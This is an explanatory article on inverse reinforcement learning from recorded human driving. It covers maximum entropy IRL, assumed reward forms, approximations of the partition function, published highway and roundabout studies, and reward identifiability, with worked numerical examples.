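# Inverse reinforcement learning from human driving: data needs, assumed reward forms and rare road conditions

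## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from recorded driving?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer from recordings of someone's actions what that person seems to have been aiming for. In driving research, the recordings are vehicle positions and speeds, sampled several times a second. The output is a reward function, a rule that scores situations or whole stretches of driving so that the choices people made tend to score well. (A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.) Engineers want such a rule because a self-driving car needs something to optimise when it plans its path and must predict what the human drivers around it will do next.

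Writing the reward by hand is difficult. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of frequent lane changes. Although both could drive, neither was confident of being able to specify how much weight each factor should get. They reported that engineers in practice adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of driving used as training data.

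### One lane change in the field's vocabulary

A driver in the right-hand lane of a highway is catching up with a slow truck while a faster car approaches from behind in the left lane. The driver can wait until the faster car has passed, pull out early and well ahead of it, or brake behind the truck and then pull out late, with the faster car close.

The *state* consists of the positions, headings and speeds of the driver's own car and the cars around it at a given instant. The *action* is what the driver then does with the steering and speed. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. They include the physics of the driver's car and the reactions of other drivers, such as whether the faster car brakes when someone pulls out in front of it. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over a few seconds. A *policy* is a rule that assigns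 an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state the driver might meet. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

That leaves the reward. Driving studies seldom attach it to raw positions. They compute *features*, measured properties such as speed or the gap to the car ahead, and in the simplest case the reward of a trajectory ζ is a weighted sum of them:

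R(ζ) = w · f(ζ) = w₁f₁(ζ) + w₂f₂(ζ) + …

A driver in a hurry who tolerates small gaps has a large positive weight on speed and a small negative weight on risk, while a more cautious driver has less weight on speed and more on avoiding risk. This kind of IRL infers only these weights. The modeller supplies the features, the dynamics and the weighted-sum form of the reward.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

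Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrated behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy that maximizes it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given a Markov decision process with the reward missing. Its running example is a car merging onto a congested freeway. Trajectories of earlier cars on entry ramps, taken from the public NGSIM highway traffic dataset, could reveal how a typical driver weighs safety against speed in that merge.

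Behavioural cloning uses the same recordings more directly. It fits a function, usually a neural network, that maps each recorded state to the action the human took, without inferring a reward. The method is simple, needs no model of the dynamics and often works. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes as an accumulation of small errors. Suppose the cloned policy steers a little late during the lane change. The car is now somewhat closer to the truck than the human drivers ever were. The recordings contain few examples from there, so the next prediction is worse and takes the car further out. In one remedy, DAgger, the learned policy drives and a human expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches. These examples are then added to the training set. DAgger works, but it needs an expert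 for repeated rounds of labelling, which a fixed archive of recordings cannot provide.

The argument for IRL is that a learned reward can still guide behaviour when the situation changes. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. If it copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but not what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has learned a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can choose sensible routes through streets absent from the data. Similarly, in the lane change, a copied habit of steering left forty metres behind a truck is specific to the traffic in which people showed it. A reward that favours speed and penalises small gaps can still rank the options when the road has a third lane or the car has weaker brakes, and a planner can work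 out new actions from that ranking. Arora and Doshi, following an argument of Stuart Russell's, add that even slight changes in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while the reward stays valid. Abbeel and Ng write that reinforcement learning is founded on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

This argument assumes a correct reward, so it holds only to the extent that the features that explained the recorded choices are also the ones that matter on the new road, and that the inferred weights are roughly right. IRL also takes more work, because someone has to model the dynamics and run a planner before the reward can be used to drive a car. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists a high demand for data among IRL's main difficulties.

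### From matching features to maximum entropy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms for the problem. They characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that picks the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

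Four years later, Abbeel and Ng avoided part of the difficulty with a method that doesn't need to identify the human's true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward equals the weights multiplied by its *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature it accumulates, with later moments discounted. A learned policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the human must therefore earn nearly the same reward under any weights of bounded size, including the human's true weights. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the human outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops once the margin is small.

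They tested this on a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and could only choose among three lanes and the verge on either side. Fifteen features recorded which of these five strips the car was in and how far away the nearest car in the same lane was. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The learned policies reproduced every style recognisably. In the nasty style, the car was in collision about 11.7 per cent of the time in the demonstration and 13.3 per cent under the learned policy. The learned weight on collisions was positive for the nasty style and negative for the nice one. Two minutes of driving yielded a lot, but the simulated world was very simple and the authors had picked features that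 suited the styles. They also chose the final policy by inspection from the algorithm's candidates, and the experiment had no true reward against which to check the weights.

When the human is not perfectly consistent, many different mixtures of behaviour match the human's average features, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) supplied one, and most later IRL work on driving builds on it.

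### The probability model, step by step

Ziebart and colleagues assign a probability P(ζ) to every possible trajectory ζ and require the average features under P to equal the average features in the recordings. Many distributions meet this requirement, so the researchers choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which grows as probability spreads more evenly. They do this to avoid adding any preference beyond what the matched features imply.

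Maximising a quantity under constraints is a standard exercise with Lagrange multipliers: one multiplier for each feature, collected in a vector w, and one more to make the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

log P(ζ) = w · f(ζ) + constant,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(w · f(ζ′)) over all possible trajectories ζ′.

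The multipliers are the reward weights. Dividing the exponentiated rewards by Z, the partition function, turns them into probabilities. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The size of the weights matters as well as their proportions, because doubling all of them describes a driver with the same preferences who acts on them more consistently.

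The maximum entropy model compares whole trajectories, which affects the probabilities it assigns. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first turn. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn gives the route with a different first turn a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, only because of where the routes split. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

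The formula can also be read as a description of how drivers choose. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) assumes that a driver imagines several trajectories, evaluates each, and then picks one at random, with better ones more likely to be picked. The exponential is then a claim about people, which could be false, rather than a cautious assumption about what the data don't determine.

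(All this assumes that an action fixes the next state. If chance plays a part, each trajectory's probability also carries a factor for how likely the dynamics make it. Ziebart and colleagues reached that version by an approximation, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later derived it properly.)

Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. For demonstrations ζ₁ to ζₙ, the logarithm of their joint probability is

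L(w) = Σᵢ [ w · f(ζᵢ) − log Zᵢ(w) ],

where Z has an index because every recorded scene offers its own alternatives. To climb towards the maximum one needs the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. The derivative of the first term is just f(ζᵢ). The derivative of log Zᵢ is Σ exp(w · f(ζ)) f(ζ) / Zᵢ, and since exp(w · f(ζ)) / Zᵢ is the probability of ζ, that is the average of the features under the model's own probabilities. So

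gradient = Σᵢ [ f(ζᵢ) − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) ],

the human's features minus the features the model expects. If the human drove faster than the model expects, the weight on speed goes up. When the two agree on average the gradient is zero and the fitting stops, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again. L has no false peaks on which the climb could get stuck.

Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to route choice. They used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route.

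### One update by hand

The lane change from earlier has three candidate trajectories. Each has a speed feature and a risk feature between 0 and 1, and the starting weights are 2 on speed and −2 on risk.

| Candidate | Speed | Risk | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: wait for the faster car to pass | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.37 |
| B: pull out early | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.46 |
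| C: brake, then pull out late | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

The exponentials add up to Z = 4.87, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. The expected speed is 0.37 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.8, or about 0.733, and the expected risk, computed the same way, is about 0.455.

Suppose the recorded driver waited (candidate A). The gradient is (0.5 − 0.733, 0.2 − 0.455), or about (−0.233, −0.255). The weight on speed shrinks because the driver gave up more speed than the model predicted. The weight on risk, already negative, becomes more negative because the driver accepted less risk than predicted. With a step of size 1, the new weights are 1.767 and −2.255. The probability of A rises from 0.37 to 0.42, and the probabilities of B and C fall slightly. If the driver had chosen B, the gradient would have been about (0.167, 0.045), and both weights would have increased.

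If A were the only evidence, each repeat of the update would make the weights larger and push the probability of A closer to 1 without reaching it. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty on large weights from L, as Huang and colleagues do. Inconsistent choices also keep the weights finite. If a driver meets this same scene ten times and picks A six times, B three times and C once, the average features are 0.65 and 0.36, and exactly one pair of weights reproduces them, about 0.28 on speed and −2.68 on risk.

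### Why Z is hard to compute for a moving car

Z is easy to compute for three candidates, but it is defined as a sum over everything the driver could have done. With only five possible actions, ten decisions a second and a three-second horizon, there are 5³⁰ action sequences, roughly 10²¹.

On a road map, this problem can be avoided. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, adding up exponentiated rewards one road segment at a time, so that all the routes sharing a segment share the calculation. This was manageable on their map of Pittsburgh, which had over 300,000 segments. However, the method needs a finite list of states, and a car on a highway has continuous position, speed and heading. Dividing each quantity into steps helps little, because eight quantities (four for the driver's own car and two for each of two neighbours) at fifty steps each already make about 39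 trillion states. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) identifies this exponential growth with the number of dimensions as the obstacle, while *Driving with Style* (2019) points to the growth over the length of the planning horizon.

The 2012 paper considers only trajectories close to the recorded one and assumes that the driver's choice was better than any small variation on it, which gives an approximate formula for Z. Huang and colleagues object that real drivers may not satisfy even this local assumption, so they use sampling instead. They generate a limited number of smooth curves that start from the same state as the recorded trajectory and keep or change lane at various speeds, then sum over those curves. *Driving with Style* also samples its alternatives, using a planner that tries different actions and discards the poorer of the redundant options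 along the way. In both methods, the sampled trajectories stand in for all possible trajectories, so the real procedure is the hand calculation above with more rows in the table.

The weights describe a preference only among the candidates on the list. If none of the candidates includes hard braking, the fit contains no evidence about how the driver feels about it, however many hours of driving were recorded.

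Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, fitted the same formula to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people who steered small one-person electric vehicles around an office corridor while chatting. For each sampled instant, their planner generates candidates, and the one closest to what the person did over the next three seconds counts as the choice. They deliberately drew a quarter of their 900 samples from moments of slow driving, because people were at cruising speed nearly all the time and the fit would otherwise not have penalised standing still. In simulation, in an aisle without obstacles, the resulting planner kept the two vehicles in a formation suited to conversation for 81 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on direction, compared with 53 to 56 per cent for the human drivers. Part of that gap probably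 arises because the fitted model only makes people more likely to choose better options, whereas the planner uses the same weights to choose the best option every time.

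## What form of reward do driving studies assume, and why?

Most driving studies assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. They usually also assume that a short list of hand-chosen features covers what matters to drivers, that the weights stay constant over time, that all drivers share them, that a trajectory's reward is the total of its rewards at each moment, and that the driver chose from a limited set of candidate trajectories. A researcher can drop any one of these five additional assumptions and keep the rest.

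### A weighted sum of hand-chosen features

Many motion planners already optimise a weighted sum, with weights that experts tune by hand, so weights learned from data can replace them directly. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared hand-tuned weights with weights learned by maximum entropy IRL, using the same prediction module for both, and found that the learned weights produced clearly more human-like plans. Weights from a maximum-margin method related to Abbeel and Ng's did almost as well. Once the features are fixed, learning the weights from data may matter more than the choice of learning method.

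Engineers can also interpret the learned weights. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) fitted six weights to cars merging into a roundabout. With the weight on forward acceleration and braking scaled to 1, the weight on departures from the speed limit was 0.10, and the weight on closeness to the other car where their paths cross was 0.02.

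A weighted sum also needs less data if the features suit the task. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* compared a weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a more flexible function, on simulated tasks with a known reward. The weighted sum needed fewer examples when some set of weights could reproduce the true reward. When the features described a robot arm only by the position of its tip, no set of weights could do so, and only the Gaussian process learned the task. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) identifies this kind of restriction on the cost function as a frequent reason why imitation fails.

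The sum is linear in the weights, but the modeller can choose features of any shape. Huang and colleagues use speed itself as a feature. With a positive weight, this feature always rewards driving faster, and only the other features can discourage it. Wu and colleagues use the squared difference from the speed limit, which penalizes driving 5 km/h too slowly and 5 km/h too fast equally. More data can change only the weights, so it cannot turn one of these reward forms into the other.

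The same goes for following distance. Huang and colleagues measure the risk from the car ahead as e^(−h), where h is the time headway, the number of seconds the driver would need to reach that car's present position. The risk is 0.37 at one second, 0.14 at two and 0.05 at three. The weight scales the whole curve, so the reward can't describe a driver who is indifferent to any headway above two seconds and very uncomfortable below it. A short headway also can't count for more on a wet road than on a dry one unless someone adds a feature that combines headway with road condition.

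Researchers keep finding features that earlier lists left out. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) fitted a linear cost to drivers in the NGSIM highway recordings with and without a courtesy feature, which penalises inconvenience to others, and the version with courtesy reproduced the human driving better. Naumann, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka compared cost functions more systematically in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior* (2020), examining how well learned ones reproduce highway driving. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig call that paper a detailed survey of features in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (2023), and then propose a new feature.

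One study assumes that drivers keep further away from a car that behaves erratically. It measured unpredictability by how badly an existing prediction model misjudged each neighbouring car over the previous 0.2 seconds, and used this to adjust the penalty for driving close to that car. The method was trained on 917 lane changes from American and German highways and tested on 163 others. The average position error fell on all seven test sets, by 1 to 14 per cent, and by about 6 per cent overall.

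Samavi and colleagues acknowledge that their new reward has seven weights instead of five, and that any feature sufficiently unrelated to the original five might have improved the fit. Testing on separate lane changes partly addresses this concern, because a feature that only fitted noise should not help there. Still, the gains are small compared with the variation between lane changes, and erratic driving was rare in the data. The improvement is a reason to try the feature elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that the feature explains why people drive this way.

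### Constant weights, shared weights and totals over time

If a driver's reward weights never change, every clip of that driver can be used to estimate the same few weights. Huang and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable in their setting because the road is a simple highway and preferences are unlikely to shift much during the minute or so that the cameras record a car. The assumption excludes a driver who loses patience after a long wait behind a truck.

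Using the same reward weights for every driver is a stronger assumption, but researchers often have little choice, because a camera above a roundabout records each car for only a few seconds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is therefore an average over the dataset. If half the drivers keep a one-second headway and the other half keep three seconds, a shared reward may make two seconds look typical, even though no driver keeps it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) raise this kind of objection in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, arguing that most traditional IRL algorithms fail to capture the diversity of human behaviour.

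Adding up the reward moment by moment makes the computation much easier. It allowed Ziebart and colleagues to work backwards through a road map one segment at a time, and Levine and Koltun to keep computing time proportional to the length of the trajectory. But a brief scare and a long period of mild discomfort can produce the same total. Suppose the risk feature is e^(−h), where h is the headway in seconds, and it is added up ten times a second for five seconds. A driver who follows at a steady two seconds accumulates 50 × 0.135, or about 6.8. A driver who spends one second at a headway of half a second and four seconds at a headway of four seconds accumulates 10 × 0.607 + 40 × 0.018, which is also about 6.8. Someone who judges a manoeuvre by its worst moment would rank these two very differently. To represent that person, the modeller has to add a feature for the smallest headway of the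 whole trajectory, which is no longer a sum over moments.

### Three approximations of the partition function

The set of candidates is limited because the partition function Z covers everything the driver could have done. Driving studies have used three main methods to avoid computing Z in full, and each makes a different assumption about the alternatives the driver rejected.

Levine and Koltun use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the reward near the recorded trajectory with a quadratic. Let u be the sequence of steering and speed controls, g the slope of the total reward at the recorded controls, and H the matrix of its curvatures there. The exponential of a quadratic is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has an exact formula, so the sum over alternatives disappears:

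log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where d is the number of control values. The first term is zero when the recorded driving sits exactly on a peak of the reward, and it becomes more negative as the slope increases. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. Fitting therefore looks for weights that place the human near the top of a sharp peak.

Suppose braking is the only control, its ideal value is 1, the reward is −w(u − 1)², and the driver brakes at u = 1.2. The reward's gradient at that point is g = −0.4w and its second derivative is H = −2w, so the log-probability is −0.04w + ½ log 2w plus a constant, which is highest at w = 12.5. A larger weight would make a miss of 0.2 too unlikely, while a smaller one would put too much probability on much bigger misses.

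The method compares what the driver did only with close variations on it. In the lane change from the previous section, it compares pulling out early with pulling out slightly earlier or later, but never with waiting for the faster car to pass. This can help when a skilled driver takes every turn well on a badly chosen route. In a simulated navigation task with examples of this sort, ordinary maximum entropy IRL did not converge on the right behaviour however many examples it received. However, the method gets no information from a driver's choice of the better of two quite different manoeuvres. It also needs features that change smoothly, so a collision feature that jumps from 0 to 1 is unsuitable because it has no useful slope.

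Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard's *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015) instead approximates Z using only the best trajectory under the current weights, according to Wu and colleagues. The gradient is then the human's features minus those of the best trajectory. In the lane-change example, candidate B, pulling out early, scores highest under the starting weights. If the driver waited instead, the gradient is (0.5 − 0.9, 0.2 − 0.5) = (−0.4, −0.3), a larger correction than the (−0.233, −0.255) from the full calculation. If the driver chose B, the gradient is zero and the weights do not change.

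Fitting the reward weights so that the single best trajectory matches the driver's average features treats the human as a near-perfect optimiser. If a driver meets the same scene ten times and waits six times, no single candidate trajectory matches those averages, so the fit does not converge. The size of the weights is also meaningless, because doubling all of them leaves the best trajectory the same. Huang and colleagues object to the assumption and to the time it takes to find a new optimum after every update.

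Sampling keeps several alternative trajectories under consideration. Wu and colleagues first generate collision-free paths through the scene, then smooth them so a car could follow them, and finally attach speeds to each path. They generate the speeds by varying the fastest physically possible plan. If another car is approaching, they do this separately for yielding and for going first, so the candidates include both options. The candidates do not depend on the reward weights, so they are generated only once.

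This approach assumes that the list is a fair sample of what the driver could have done, and duplicates alone can violate that assumption. If the list for the lane change contained ten nearly identical versions of waiting and one each of the other two options, the probability of waiting would rise from 0.37 to 0.86 under the same weights. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the range of feature values into bins and resample until each bin holds about the same number of trajectories. In free driving, this cut their average error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging traffic, it made the recorded trajectories more probable but slightly increased the error, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

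Their sampler discards any path that hits something. This saves effort, but the fit then includes no comparison between safe driving and a crash, so the planner that uses the reward must rule out collisions by other means. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) avoids a fixed list by using Langevin sampling, which starts from a sequence of controls and repeatedly nudges it towards lower cost while adding random noise. The samples therefore reflect the current weights, but the computer has to produce new ones after every update.

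### How the approximations compare

Wu and colleagues compared all three on recordings of American roundabouts from the INTERACTION dataset. For free driving, they used 80 trajectories for training and 33 for testing. For merging, they used 150 pairs of interacting cars for training and 83 for testing. They also included guided cost learning, which trains one neural network for the reward and another for the driving policy. It received raw trajectories, while the other methods received four features for free driving and six for merging. Finally, they applied what the methods had learned to merging areas with different road layouts. The table gives the average distance between predicted and recorded trajectories, in metres, and the training time.

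| Method | Free driving, familiar road | Free driving, new road | Merging, familiar road | Merging, new road | Training time in minutes (free, merging) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6, 5 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60, 90 |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1800, 1260 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40, 30 |

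The saving in time is clear. Sampling and the Laplace approximation are almost equally accurate for free driving on the familiar road, but their accuracy differs more in merging. This would be expected if the main choice in merging is between yielding and going first, since a local approximation never compares the two. Wu and colleagues also report that sampling gave the recorded trajectories the highest likelihood. This is weaker evidence, because they calculated the likelihood for every method on candidates from their own sampler, and only their own weights had been fitted to such candidates.

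The neural network did badly everywhere, and especially badly on new roads. Wu and colleagues suggest that its training set was too small and that noise in the recordings worsened its results. With 80 to 150 examples, a few sensible features worked better than a more flexible reward. However, the experiment changed both the form of the reward and the inputs, so it doesn't show how a network would have done with the same features as the other models.

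Wu and colleagues' errors are a few centimetres partly because the alternative trajectories they consider share both the starting point and the goal of the recorded one. Knowing where the car ends up removes much of the uncertainty, and studies that fix only the start report errors of metres.

### A standard case: Huang and colleagues on US Highway 101

Huang and colleagues fix only the start. They combine most of the assumptions above and test one of them by fitting a separate reward for each driver. Their data are NGSIM recordings from a 640-metre section of US Highway 101 with five main lanes, made between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m. The recordings give the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles ten times a second.

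The reward has eight features: speed, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, forward jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), risk from the car ahead, risk from the car behind, collision, and the total braking the driver forces on others. The researchers set the collision weight by hand and learned the other seven.

For each scene, the researchers generated about thirty five-second candidate trajectories. Each ends in the car's own lane or an adjacent one, at a speed within 5 m/s of the initial speed, in steps of 1 m/s. A polynomial curve connects the start to each end state. Real driving is too jerky to resemble such curves, so the researchers also replaced each recorded trajectory with a polynomial that has the same start and end. The learned weights on comfort therefore describe a smoothed version of what people did.

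The features also depend on how the other cars respond. Vehicles within 50 metres follow their recorded paths until the modelled car, or a vehicle it has already slowed down, gets too close in front of them. From then on, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

The researchers picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes. They divided each vehicle's 50-to-70-second passage into 50 five-second clips and randomly assigned 35 to training and 15 to testing. For comparison, they fitted one shared reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. In one overtaking scene, the driver's personal reward gave a probability of nearly 75 per cent to the move the driver actually made, which was to the right.

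They measured accuracy by the distance between the predicted and real positions after five seconds. On the test clips, this error averaged 2.07 metres with personal rewards and 2.68 metres with the shared reward. A rule-based model that combines the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL, a rule for when to change lane, had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 metres.

Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. In one variant, they dropped the feature for braking forced on other cars. In another, they kept the surrounding cars on their recorded paths whatever the modelled car did. The errors below are again in metres.

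| Variant | Personal, training | Personal, test | Shared, training | Shared, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 1.57 | 2.07 | 2.23 | 2.68 |
| Without the feature for forced braking | 1.71 | 2.20 | 2.47 | 3.41 |
| Other cars frozen to recorded paths | 1.53 | 2.15 | 2.16 | 3.17 |

Keeping the other cars on their recorded paths improved the fit to the training clips but worsened the results on the test clips. Huang and colleagues think the cause lies in the partition function. If the other cars don't make room, many reasonable candidate trajectories end in a crash or near miss and drop out of the comparison, so the recorded choice looks better than it should. The other drivers had also already reacted to what this driver did, so their movements fit the true trajectory better than any alternative. The model can therefore fit the training clips well without learning much about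 the driver's preferences.

Even the full model uses information that a car on the road would not have, because the other vehicles follow their real future paths unless the modelled car disturbs them. When the researchers replaced those paths with forecasts, the test error of the personal rewards rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres, while that of the shared reward rose only from 2.68 to 2.72. The personal rewards were still more accurate, but their advantage shrank by a third.

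### How much weight the errors can bear

The test clips hardly represent new conditions. The researchers cut 50 clips of five seconds each, or 250 seconds in total, from at most 70 seconds of driving, so the clips must overlap. If they are evenly spaced over a one-minute passage, each begins about 1.1 seconds after the one before and shares nearly four of its five seconds with it. With a random split, more than nine in ten test clips would then have an immediate neighbour in the training set. This is an inference from the paper's description of the split, but the arithmetic makes another reading unlikely.

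The overlap matters most when comparing personal and shared rewards. Each personal reward is tested mostly on seconds that were also used to train it. The shared reward was trained on only 20 vehicles, so at least 80 of the 100 test drivers were not in its training data. The difference between 2.07 and 2.68 metres probably comes partly from real differences between drivers and partly from this overlap. Training on the first half of each passage and testing on the second would better show how much each contributes.

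The comparison with the simpler models has a different problem. For the learned rewards, the error is the distance to the closest of the three most probable candidates, while the rule-based and constant-velocity models get only one guess each. Three guesses help a lot. Two candidates in the same lane whose final speeds differ by 1 m/s end up 2.5 metres apart, so three neighbouring speeds cover 7.5 metres of road to within 1.25 metres. The benefit of the extra guesses is also an inference from the definition of the measure, and it is impossible to work out from the averages how much of the advantage over the simpler models' 4.50 and 4.99 metres would remain with a single guess. The comparison between personal and shared rewards is unaffected, since both get three guesses.

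Comparisons within the table are more reliable because every row uses the same clips and the same measure. They support the claims that the features should include forced braking and that the candidates need other drivers who react.

Huang and colleagues write that a linear reward with constant weights may not hold in the real world, that hand-made features cannot capture everything that influences a driver, and that their candidates may not cover all possible manoeuvres. For a car that starts at a steady speed, the hardest braking among the candidates peaks at 1.5 m/s², half the comfortable rate in their own model of the surrounding traffic. They suggest using a neural network for the reward and building candidates from five one-second pieces to allow more complicated movements. They caution that they have used the reward only to rank ready-made candidates, and leave open whether it could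 be used to drive a car in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the system has to find its own actions.

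## Why can driving data not settle on one reward?

More recordings make the estimated weights more precise, but they cannot separate rewards that lead to the same driving policy, because those rewards also lead to the same recordings. A reward is *identifiable* from a certain kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would rule out every other reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the failure of identifiability to the model of behaviour, whatever the estimation method.

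The ambiguity is greatest when the only requirement is that the driver's behaviour be optimal under the reward. Any constant reward, such as Ng and Russell's zero reward, then fits all driving. Excluding constant rewards helps little, because if a driver always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other fits the behaviour perfectly while adding no information to the recordings.

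Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious source of ambiguity in 1999, known as *potential-based shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state. At every step, add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

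[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The driver is already in s₀ when deciding, so every option's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

A driver who moves into the left lane may like being there, or she may expect to pass a truck a minute later. Shaping shifts reward between these two explanations by adding a bonus when she enters the lane and subtracting it afterwards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL.

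### Two rewards that part on a wet road

A car approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s (72 km/h). On a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s² and stop within 25 metres. The driver can start braking 60 metres before the queue, start 30 metres before it, or not brake at all.

Two rewards could describe this driver. Both give 1 point for driving at full speed from the 60-metre mark to the 30-metre mark, which saves time. The *crash reward* also deducts 10 points for hitting the queue. The *braking-point reward* instead deducts 10 points for passing the 30-metre mark without braking, and nothing for hitting the queue. On a wet road the car brakes at only 4 m/s², so its braking distance doubles to 50 metres.

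| Driver's choice | Dry: outcome | Dry: crash reward | Dry: braking-point reward | Wet: outcome | Wet: crash reward | Wet: braking-point reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake at 60 m | stops | 0 | 0 | stops | 0 | 0 |
| Brake at 30 m | stops | 1 | 1 | crashes | −9 | 1 |
| Do not brake | crashes | −9 | −9 | crashes | −9 | −9 |

Under the maximum entropy formula, both rewards predict that on the dry road the driver brakes at 60 metres 27 per cent of the time and at 30 metres 73 per cent, and almost never crashes. Dry-road recordings therefore give no evidence for one reward over the other. On the wet road, the crash reward predicts braking at 60 metres more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The braking-point reward still predicts braking at 30 metres 73 per cent of the time, which is too late to avoid hitting the queue.

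The two rewards differ by a shaping term whose potential is −10 in the crashed state and 0 in every other state, with γ = 1 because the episode is short. On the dry road, the only action that leads to a crash is passing the 30-metre mark without braking, so the deduction applies to that action.

If the shaping term were recalculated on the wet road, using the state the car reaches there, the deduction would apply to late braking too, and the rewards would still favour the same behaviour. Shaping calculated this way doesn't change the best behaviour under any dynamics. The problem arises when the reward is fixed for each state and action, because its values then still reflect what those actions lead to on a dry road. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) state the general result that rewards that are indistinguishable under one set of dynamics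 can predict different behaviour under another.

### What an inconsistent driver reveals

Cao and colleagues study an *entropy-regularised* driver, who maximises the reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. A larger λ makes the driver less consistent. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is the maximum entropy model that most driving studies use. Because the driver is inconsistent, researchers can infer from the frequency of each action how much better it is than the others, not only which is best. They can also rule out a constant reward, because it would make this driver use all actions equally often, which real drivers do not do.

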